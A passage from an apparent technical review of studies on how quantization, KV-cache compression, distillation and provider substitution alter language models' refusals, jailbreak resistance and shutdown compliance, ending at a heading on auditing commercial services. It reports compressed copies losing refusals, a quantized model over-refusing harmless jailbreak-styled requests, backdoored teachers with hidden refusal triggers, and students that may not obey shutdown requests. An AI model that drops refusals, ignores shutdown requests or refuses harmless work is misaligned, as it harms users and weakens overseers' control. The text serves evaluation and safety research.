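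Each combination answered 735 prompts on tasks such as summarization, coding and creative writing. Automatic metrics measured the quality of the answers, partly by comparing them with reference answers (as BERTScore does). Another 468 prompts tested refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal), truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar labels a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. In a near case, quality may fall by up to 5 points.

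Nine copies met the rule and one was a near case. Their refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points. Four of the ten were:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K, 2 bits | −2.12 | −11.36 |

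Someone who tested safety only when quality dropped would probably have approved all ten copies. Seven were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, and the other three used llama.cpp's 2-bit and 3-bit formats. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals, which is easier to notice.

An 8-point rise in quality after compression is odd, because rounding only adds error. Something else may have changed too, such as how the software formats prompts, since Kadadekar ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies with different software from the llama.cpp copies. The results also depend on how refusals are scored. When a language model judged the replies, the largest change was 51 points for GPTQ and 8 points for the 3-bit format, so the one 3-bit case would not meet the 10-point rule. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and Kadadekar reports that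 using it changed none of the ten classifications. The biggest losses are too large for the choice of judge to explain.

### Why a pooled correlation misleads

Kadadekar computed correlations between quality measures and safety measures separately for each model. Each of the 36 pairings had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others, so these ten copies don't appear to be exceptions to a general link between quality and refusal.

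Pooling results from different models can hide a tradeoff between quality and refusal within one of them. Suppose three versions of model A score 90, 88 and 86 on quality and refuse 95%, 92% and 89% of harmful requests. Three versions of model B score 56, 58 and 60 and refuse 60%, 55% and 50%. Across all six versions, the correlation between quality and refusal is 0.97, because A scores higher than B on both. But within B, refusals fall as quality rises. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation would mislead someone compressing model B, who needs to know how quality and refusal are related within B.

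The 36 split pairings are weaker evidence than they seem. If quality and refusal were unrelated, all six models would have the same sign only 1 time in 32, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would split by chance. The result shows no dependable relation across these models, but it does not establish that quality and refusal really move in opposite directions in any one of them.

### Changed labels and shifted rates

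Before attributing a change in refusals to quantization, an evaluator needs to know how much refusals change without any important change to the model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured this with 8-bit copies of three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each original and its copy received the same 562 harmful requests and always chose the most probable next token. Each reply had a "forced start", meaning that the model continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. An automated judge then labeled each reply as harmful or not.

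Running the same original twice gave identical text. The 8-bit copies assigned ordinary text nearly the same likelihood as the originals did, but only 7% to 35% of their replies matched the originals' word for word. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The overall rate of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and none of these changes differs significantly from zero.

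Changed labels and a shifted rate are separate quantities. If only the copy complies on $a$ of $N$ prompts, and only the original complies on $b$ of them, then

$$\text{changed labels}=\frac{a+b}{N},\qquad \text{rate shift}=\frac{a-b}{N}$$

The arithmetic of answer flips also applies to compliance. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B had $a=68$ and $b=33$, so 18.0% of its labels changed and the rate rose by 6.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B had 52 of each, so slightly more of its labels changed (18.5%) but its rate stayed the same. If compression favored neither direction, so that each change was like a fair coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 68 to 33 would occur about six times in 10,000.

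Kaya attributes the changed labels to replies near the boundary between complying and refusing, where a different early token is enough to change the outcome. Random sampling has much the same effect as rounding: with it, labels differed between two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B on 18.9% of prompts, and between the original and the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. A different answer to a single shutdown prompt is therefore weak evidence that a copy has changed in general, and a test needs enough prompts to measure a rate.

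#### How large the noise floor is

An 8-bit copy is a convenient noise floor, and results on harmless inputs support using it as one. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) gave two models 2,400 decisions, such as sorting a customer's message by intent. Restarting the server, switching software, or using a different batch size or low-level routine changed between 0 and 0.92% of the decisions. llama.cpp's 8-bit format changed 0.88% for one model and 1.04% for the other, close to the top of that range. The 4-bit formats changed 3.5% to 5.8%.

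Rates of harmful replies also vary from run to run. *SafeStart* (2026) describes reruns of unchanged models on 472 harmful requests, in a new random order each time, where the rate moved by up to 2.75 points. A shift of 2 or 3 points can therefore occur without any change to the model.

Some 8-bit copies are poor references for noise. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models below 2 billion parameters with a scheme that also rounds intermediate values to 8 bits. The 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B refused about 10 points more often than the original, and its replies depended on which other prompts were in the same batch. Shuffling the 520 prompts changed 35 refusal labels at 8 bits and only one at 16 bits. The overall refusal rate was far steadier than the individual labels, rising 9.2 points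 in one order and 10.0 in the other.

### Two shifts of opposite sign

At 4 bits, Kaya found two shifts well above the 8-bit noise floor. They came from different models, in different tests, and had opposite signs. The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts and left the model to begin its own reply (a "free start"). The table shows the change in the share of requests with which each 4-bit copy complied, according to the automated judge:

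| Test | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) | Qwen3-4B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start, 562 harmful requests | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start, 400 jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, while its 8-bit copy stayed within 1.3 points of the original. An earlier exploratory test on 200 prompts had shown a 10-point rise for Qwen3-4B, which shrank to 3.8 points on the new prompts.

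The compressed Llama refused ordinary safe requests about as often as the original, but it refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original. It seems to have become more sensitive to that style of prompt, whether or not the request is harmful, rather than simply safer. Testing it only with a forced start would have shown no change.

### Random, reversed and scaled rounding errors

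These shifts have two possible explanations. Refusal might be so sensitive that any disturbance of this size shifts a given model in the same direction, or the direction might depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaya added artificial errors to the original weights. If $W$ stands for the weights and $E$ for the real 4-bit rounding error, then $W+E$ is the quantized model, $W-E$ has the error reversed, and $W+aE$ has it scaled by $a$. Six more versions had random errors of the same size, three made by shuffling the real errors among neighboring weights and three by adding Gaussian noise.

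| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

The specific error determines most of the change. A first-order approximation helps to explain the pattern. Let $f(W)$ be the model's overall tendency to comply. For a small error,

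$$f(W+aE)\approx f(W)+a\,\nabla f(W)\cdot E$$

The change is proportional to $a$, so it grows with the error and changes sign when the error does. Random errors are equally likely to point toward compliance or refusal, so they average out, but a single one can still move the rate by several points, as happened with Llama.

Neither reversed version differs significantly from its original when tested alone, although each differs clearly from the real 4-bit copy. The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's shifts under the real and reversed errors average −3.3 points, so up to a third of its real shift may not depend on the sign of the error. Its three shuffled versions shift by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Six random draws also give only a rough idea of what a typical disturbance does.

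### Where the studies seem to disagree

Kadadekar found that 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies often refused far less than their originals, whereas Kaya found that after quantization one model complied more, one complied less and one showed no clear change. Abbas and colleagues report that *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found almost no effect from 4-bit quantization for most models and larger effects from sampling temperature. In their own study, Abbas and colleagues found that four of eight models refused significantly less at 4 bits and none refused significantly more.

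Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 20.9 points less often than its original, while Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. These results are compatible if each change depends on a specific rounding error, because two programs can produce different errors from the same model at the same number of bits. The studies used different software to make the copies and different prompts, and neither shows which difference matters more. Both show that a result for "Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits" need not hold for another 4-bit copy of that model.

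Both studies found only small changes in overall refusal or compliance rates with llama.cpp's popular Q4_K_M format. Judge-scored refusal changed by at most 2.73 points in Kadadekar's six models. In Kaya's tests, compliance changed by −1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither change was significant. None of these shifts is larger than those in *SafeStart*'s reruns of unchanged models. Individual labels still changed on 15.8% and 11.5% of Kaya's prompts.

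The extra bits in Q4_K_M do not fully explain its good results. It uses about 5 bits per weight, including scaling factors, but another format of the same size raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.1 points. Kadadekar also rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after the full set of safety checks. The format has done well in these tests, but they give no basis for predicting that it will do well on the next model.

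#### Errors in the scoring of refusals

Some of the disagreement may come from the automated scoring. Suppose that the true refusal rate is $\pi$, that a detector recognizes a share $s$ of refusals, and that it correctly passes a share $c$ of other replies. Abbas and colleagues write the measured rate as

$$m=s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)$$

If a model refuses 60% of requests and the detector flags 90% of refusals with no false alarms, the measured refusal rate is 54%. If quantization changes only the wording of the refusals, so that the detector flags 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 48% even though the model still refuses 60% of requests.

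In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deleted 70% of the values that a small Qwen model stored for long prompts, which is a different kind of compression from quantization. A search for stock phrases found refusals in 98.0% of replies before the deletion and 80.5% after, while a trained classifier found them in 99.0% before and 99.5% after. A person read the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these replies declined the request without using a standard phrase.

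In these studies, the direction of a shift is more reliable than its size. Abbas and colleagues found that their first keyword list missed refusals with a curly apostrophe. Their corrected detector measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits, while an estimate calibrated on human labels gave 3.6 points. Harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The calibrated estimate assumes that a given detector verdict is equally likely to be right at both precisions, which their small set of human labels cannot confirm. Kaya also labeled some replies by hand without seeing which model had written them. These labels gave a shift of +19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, with an interval from 6 to 33, compared with the judge's +6.2.

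### Refusals lost to a compressed attention cache

Rounding the KV cache, which stores intermediate values that the attention mechanism reads for every new token, also saves memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded only this cache in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits. They counted how many prompts each original model refused but the version with the rounded cache complied with.

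Perplexity did not reliably show whether quantizing the cache had changed what a model refused. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B had a perplexity only 1.03 times its normal value, yet it complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose to 31.0, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Perplexity did track refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B, where both got much worse at 6 bits.

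The 15.2% counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so it is not a rate shift in Kaya's sense. It probably includes some ordinary label changes near the boundary, and changes from compliance to refusal might offset some of these. Such label changes don't plausibly explain the larger losses. Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all its refusals with a 3-bit cache but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits, so a good result at one precision is weak evidence about the next lower one.

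Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between perplexity and refusal to how a model represents each. Perplexity reflects all of the model's intermediate values, while refusal depends on a small subset. If the signals in that subset are weak, the same amount of noise damages them far more. A shared rounding scale makes this worse. Suppose the values in one layer run from −15 to 15. Four bits divide this range into 15 steps of 2 units. A channel whose values stay between 0.5 and 1.5 then always rounds to 1 and loses any information it carried.

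The remedy depends on where the important values are. For Gemma 2 at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced the share of lost refusals from 92.0% to 2.7%. That did almost nothing for Qwen 2.5 7B at 4 bits, but keeping the cache of its first two layers at 16 bits reduced the share from 90.3% to 1.9%.

### Distance on harmless text and behavior on harmful requests

Kaya's experiment also tests fairly directly whether distance predicts refusal. For each altered model, Kaya measured the average drop in log-probability on the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts. This average is closely related to the forward KL divergence but not equal to it, because the original wrote its replies by always choosing the most probable token.

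This distance did not predict the change in refusals. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reversed error and the six random ones all gave distances between 0.061 and 0.069 nats per token, while the changes in compliance ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The real 4-bit copy was closer to the original, at 0.038 nats, but its behavior changed more than in any of these seven cases. Among Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit formats, the one with the largest distance (0.265 nats) had no significant shift.

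The approximation used earlier for KL suggests why. For small errors, KL grows with the square of the error, so reversing the error leaves KL roughly the same. But the refusal rate changes in proportion to the error, so the same reversal turns an increase in refusals into a decrease. A formula based on KL alone therefore can't determine whether a copy will refuse more or less.

The size of the shift is also easy to underestimate, because a distance that looks negligible can accompany a shift that a direct test would detect. Halving Llama's rounding error reduced the distance by a factor of more than seven, from 0.038 to 0.005 nats, but the drop in compliance shrank only from 10.3 to 5.8 points.

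Quantization methods often choose their rounding to minimize this kind of distance. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim et al., 2025) adds a second goal, which pushes the copy away from the model as it was before fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting copy had a slightly worse perplexity than the best competing method (8.41 against 8.29) but a better safety score (60.1 against 57.5, with 62.6 for the original). The safety test uses multiple-choice questions, so it measures knowledge of what is safe more than refusals.

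Comparing replies to the harmful requests themselves works better. Kadadekar built a warning score from changes in how refusals begin and in their length. It flagged all ten problem copies and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies low-risk. But Kadadekar tuned the score on the same 45 copies, and computing it requires the harmful requests that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters in Kadadekar's study, 4 billion in Kaya's, and 1.7 billion in Abbas and colleagues'. Larger models may be more robust at moderate precision. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, was safe with a 4-bit cache, while Mistral 7B was not. But with a 2-bit cache, even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost 98.4% of its refusals.

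## Distilled students that do not match their teachers

A quantized copy starts from the original model's weights, so its outputs usually stay close to the original's unless the rounding is severe. A distilled student usually starts from different weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Most people judge the student by its benchmark score, but it can score well without behaving like its teacher.

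In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished fidelity, which is how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions, from generalization, which is how well the student does on new data of the same kind. They measured fidelity by the share of test inputs on which both models choose the same answer, and by the average KL divergence with the teacher's distribution as the first argument. Their models were small classifiers, mostly of images.

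The students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, without the correct answers. For each input, training minimized

$$-\tau^2\sum_j p_\tau(j)\ln q_\tau(j)$$

where $p_\tau$ and $q_\tau$ are the teacher's and student's class probabilities after dividing the raw scores by a temperature $\tau$. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the student also learns from the classes that the teacher considers unlikely. At $\tau=1$ the expression equals the forward KL plus a constant. An exact match with the teacher is therefore the best possible solution, and the question is how close training gets to it.

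### How far students fall short

In one easy case, a student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, and the student had the same architecture and was trained on the teacher's predictions for a much larger collection of characters. With larger networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, although the two again had the same architecture.

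Stanton and colleagues got similar results on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model labels as positive or negative. Some of their teachers were ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks:

| Data | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
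| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |

With a single teacher on IMDB, the student's and teacher's accuracies differ by one point, but the two models disagree on 13.5% of the reviews. Each review has only two possible labels, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The student is therefore right on about 7.3% of reviews where the teacher is wrong, and wrong on about 6.3% where the teacher is right. These are answer flips, as in quantized copies. For this reason, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded.

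Higher fidelity to the teacher does not always make a student more accurate. On CIFAR-100, students of a single network became less accurate as they agreed with it more. They had started out more accurate than the teacher, which they could only do by disagreeing with it. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks and clearly better than the student, fidelity and accuracy rose together.

### Two good models agree anyway

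Agreement also needs a baseline, because models that are usually right usually agree. If two models have accuracies $a$ and $b$, both are right on at least $a+b-1$ of the inputs, and only one is right on at least $|a-b|$ of them. So

$$a+b-1\;\le\;\text{agreement}\;\le\;1-|a-b|$$

Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70%. This higher agreement does not make the middle model a better copy, since neither it nor the weakest model learned from the strongest.

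The control is a second student, distilled by the same procedure from a different teacher. If this student agrees with the first teacher as often as that teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general competence. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the unrelated students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as its own students did. So 85% agreement between a student and its teacher may reflect very little copying.

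Shared mistakes are better evidence of a teacher's influence than overall agreement, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares distilled students that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions, with the same students trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, which a classifier should reject, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. So distillation transmits something specific to the teacher, even when overall agreement barely shows it.

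### Why training does not find the match

The mismatch is not mainly due to students being too small. The CIFAR-100 student had the same architecture as its teacher, and doubling the depth of a student raised agreement by only 2 to 3 points. Stanton and colleagues then examined the distillation data and the training process.

If the training set has too few inputs, many different students can fit the teacher's answers on it equally well, so adding inputs should narrow the choice. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, blending pairs of images gave the highest agreement with the teacher, 86%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping at the same temperature. Adding random noise or unrelated images made the student worse on every measure.

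The choice of images might also matter, since students often learn from the same images that the teacher trained on, and the teacher's answers on those are unusually confident. Stanton and colleagues split the training images in half and trained the teacher on one half. A student that learned from the other half matched the teacher better but was less accurate than one that reused the teacher's half. The best student learned from both halves, but still agreed with the teacher only about 85% of the time.

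The larger problem was that students didn't match the teacher even on the inputs they trained on. A student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on 95% of the distillation data when that data included 50,000 added synthetic images, but on only 60% when it combined several kinds of image distortion. Yet the combined distortions led to better agreement on test images than some milder ones did. A student needs many varied inputs to learn how the teacher behaves on new ones, but that variety makes the teacher harder to match on the training data.

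Longer training helped only a little. A smaller network reached 79% agreement on its distillation data after 300 passes and 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the trained teacher's weights and random ones. The student still matched the teacher poorly after training when the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. So a good match existed, but ordinary training did not find it from a distant start. Starting from the teacher's weights from before its own training made no difference.

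Quantization starts from the teacher's trained weights, so it avoids this difficulty. A distilled student and a quantized copy may have the same accuracy for different reasons.

### Fidelity in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved math performance by 10.4% for the smallest Qwen student and 0.2% for the largest. Agreement between small students and their 14-billion-parameter teacher on final answers reached 89.1% and 94.5% on two sets of arithmetic word problems. That is higher than in most of the image experiments, but competent models often agree on such problems anyway, and the study has no student of an independent teacher to measure that baseline agreement.

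A student's agreement with its teacher was a poor guide to the student's performance. The rank correlation between the two was negative on all six math tests, ranging from −0.09 to −0.63, and significant on two. None of the eight correlations on commonsense tests was significant. Overlap in wording between the student's and teacher's reasoning was no better a guide. These correlations combine students of different sizes. Size affects both agreement and the gain from distillation, so combining sizes could hide a relation among students of the same size.

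Even a student that solves a task differently from its teacher can depend heavily on the teacher's outputs to learn it. When Ramesh and colleagues added strong random noise to a 3-billion-parameter teacher's scores, the math accuracy of its smallest student fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, report what looks like the opposite result. They varied the amount of training data and compared each distilled student with an identical one trained on the correct labels. Distillation helped most when data was scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, it raised accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8%, while with the full set it added 2.1 points to 74.4%. The students that gained the most accuracy also gained the most agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%.

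Part of that correlation follows from the limits on agreement given above, which are higher for more accurate students. If the teacher's accuracy is about 74%, a student at 35.4% can agree with it on at most 61% of inputs, and a student at 60.8% on at most 86%. Comparing against the student trained on labels doesn't remove this effect, because that student is also less accurate. The two results are compatible if becoming more like the teacher helps a student that is much worse than the teacher, but stops helping once the student is about as good.

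### Agreement that breaks under small changes

A teacher and student can agree on one input but disagree on another that a person could hardly tell apart from it. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) calls the second input an adversarial disagreement example. Formally, the two models choose the same class for $x$ but different classes for some $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. For images, $\varepsilon$ limits how much any pixel may change. The paper's measure, distillation agreement, is the share of all test inputs on which the two models agree and for which no such $x'$ exists.

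Nobody can check every $x'$, so Lamb and colleagues searched for disagreements with an algorithm that changes the image step by step in the most damaging direction. A failed search does not prove that no disagreement exists, so the true figures may be lower than these for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes:

| Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | Standard distillation | Faithful distillation |
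|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 42% | 71% |
| 12 | 31% | 57% |
| 20 | 13% | 43% |

At each training step, faithful distillation searched for the small change to the image that made the student's and teacher's outputs differ most, then trained the student to match the teacher on the changed image. This made the student much more consistent with the teacher, but for most images, some change still made them disagree once large changes were allowed. On simpler images of handwritten digits, agreement at the largest change tested was 68.7% with standard distillation and 91.1% with faithful distillation.

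Lamb and colleagues also computed upper bounds on how much a student can differ from its teacher near an input. They call a student an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-faithful imitator around an input if no class probability differs from the teacher's by more than $\delta$ anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of it. For the faithful CIFAR-10 student and pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255, the search found differences averaging 0.187, but the method could guarantee only an average of at most 0.474. At 12 out of 255, even for networks this small, the bound was 0.989, which is almost uninformative because no difference can exceed 1.

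In text, the closest equivalent of a slightly changed pixel is probably a rewording. A student that obeys "please shut down now" in a test could respond differently to the same request in other words. These image results don't show how often that would happen, but they are a reason to test many wordings.

### Similarity in the use of tools

For a model used as an agent, the important differences may be in what it does. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sequences of tool calls that agents made in simulated customer service. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to look up an order or cancel a flight.

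Two agents can make the same tool call simply because the task requires it. For example, neither can cancel a flight without calling the cancellation tool. Yang and colleagues therefore define a tool as mandatory if every model that completed the task used it, and optional if only some did. Suppose a task has three mandatory tools and two optional ones, and the teacher uses one of the optional tools while the student uses both. They agree on four of the five tools (80%), but on only one of the two optional ones (50%). Counting all tools instead of only the optional ones raised the similarity between unrelated models by 12.2 points on average.

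Their action graph similarity averages this agreement on optional tools with two other scores. One compares the order in which agents tend to make calls, such as whether they check a record before or after changing it, or whether they retry after an error. The other compares how agents use the result of one call in later ones.

To test the measure on a known case of distillation, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 task records from Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, served as a control:

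| Similarity to | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (teacher) | Action graph similarity | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Claude (teacher) | Optional tools alone | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 (control) | Action graph similarity | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek R1 (control) | Optional tools alone | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The student moved toward its teacher and slightly away from the control. A simpler measure, which counts the edits needed to turn one graph of calls into the other, showed the student moving toward both (0.23 and 0.20). Like the independent teacher in the image experiments, the control separates imitation from general improvement at the task.

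The student's move toward Claude is more convincing than its move away from R1. Changing only the sampling temperature shifted two other models' similarity scores by about 0.04 to 0.05, as much as the student's similarity to R1 fell. Most of the gain in similarity to Claude came from how the student reused results, where its score rose from 0.73 to 0.99. Its similarity to R1 on the same measure also rose, from 0.71 to 0.87, so part of the gain probably reflects competence. The experiment has only one student, whose training records came from the same benchmark's airline and retail tasks.

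Comparing tool use captures choices that top-token agreement largely misses. Top-token agreement is measured under teacher forcing, where the student's choices don't affect what it sees next, and the decision to make one more call may depend on a single token among thousands. In one exchange task, Claude and Kimi-K2 first looked up the customer by email, while GPT-5 used the name and postal code from the start. All three completed the task. A text comparison would mix this difference in lookup method with every difference in phrasing.

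The same applies when someone interrupts an agent halfway through a task and tells it to stop. The agent may stop at once, finish a pending change first, or announce that it is stopping and then make another tool call. Comparing actions would distinguish these cases if the tasks included such an interruption, but averaging over ordinary customer-service tasks would not.

### Inputs outside the distillation data

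Training minimizes the student's average distance from its teacher on the distillation data, so the student's behavior on inputs outside that data does not affect the average. Shutdown requests, for example, are rare enough that a large set of ordinary prompts may contain none. The student could then match its teacher perfectly on every prompt in the set, but its response to a shutdown request would depend on its starting weights and on how it generalizes from other prompts.

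Such generalization can be surprisingly broad. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students picked up some of the teacher's benchmark performance from number sequences the teacher generated. Rare conditional behavior carried over less well. Some teachers had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time it appeared. Students trained on these teachers' sampled text inherited little of this refusal, while students trained on their scores for every possible token could inherit substantially more. This is probably because sampled text shows only one token at each position, while the scores also show how probable a refusal was.

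Compliance with shutdown requests may be lost in the same way, particularly in students that learn from text alone. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that truthfulness and ethical judgment suffer because the distillation data contains few examples of them, and because a small student uses its limited capacity for common patterns. The paper did not test that explanation, but its repairs show that such behavior can change with little effect on ordinary performance. In small GPT-2 students, a repair improved a measure of ethical judgment by 5.3% to 8.6%, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.6%.

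If the distillation data contains no shutdown requests, high agreement between student and teacher on that data is weak evidence that they would respond alike to one. Agreement on new prompts of the same kind is better evidence about ordinary use, but those prompts don't include shutdown requests either.

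## The same model served by different companies

Many people use a language model through a company that runs it for them. They send prompts and read replies, but can't inspect the weights, the number format or any hidden instructions. A safety team's tests and approval of a model apply to the service only if the service runs that model. The company has a reason to substitute a quantized copy or a smaller model, because either is cheaper to run. It may also make an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's own service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

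Simple checks do not reliably show which model a company is serving. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts asking models to identify themselves. The answers gave the right family and developer, but not reliably the right size or number format, and a hidden instruction could usually make them name a different model. Classifiers trained to distinguish an original model's text from an 8-bit copy's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The paper also compared several services with a local copy of the same model, all set to always choose the most probable token. Over 100 prompts, the texts never matched exactly.

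### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a statistical test on two samples. The null hypothesis is that the reference model $p$ and the service $q$ give every reply $y$ the same probability on every prompt $x$ in the test:

$$H_0:\; p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for all } y \text{ and all } x \text{ with } D(x)>0$$

The tester collects one sample of replies from the reference model and one from the service, using the same prompts and sampling settings. In the main simulations, the prompts were 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages. Each model continued each excerpt about ten times, generating up to 50 tokens each time.

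A string kernel is a function that scores how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, so "Stop the job now" and "Stop the task now" score 3 if each word is a token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average score within each sample with the average score between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim p}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p,\,y'\sim q}[k(y,y')]$$

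With this kernel, the formula has a simple meaning. Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability that the reference model's reply has token $v$ at position $i$. Two of its replies match at that position with probability $\sum_v p_i(v)^2$, and the other terms work the same way, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\sum_i\sum_v\big(p_i(v)-q_i(v)\big)^2$$

If the reference model begins its reply with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, and the service begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, the first position contributes 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

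The formula also shows that the test can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model answers "yes, stopping" or "no, continuing" and another answers "yes, continuing" or "no, stopping", each half the time. Each token is equally common at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the kernel works with few samples. A kernel that counts only identical replies would separate any two models given enough samples, but it would need many because replies of 50 tokens rarely repeat exactly.

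Even two samples from the same model give a nonzero statistic by chance, so the tester draws many pairs of samples from the reference model and computes the statistic for each pair. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the one observed for the service. If the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning on code after a single pass through the data, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

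#### The audit of commercial services

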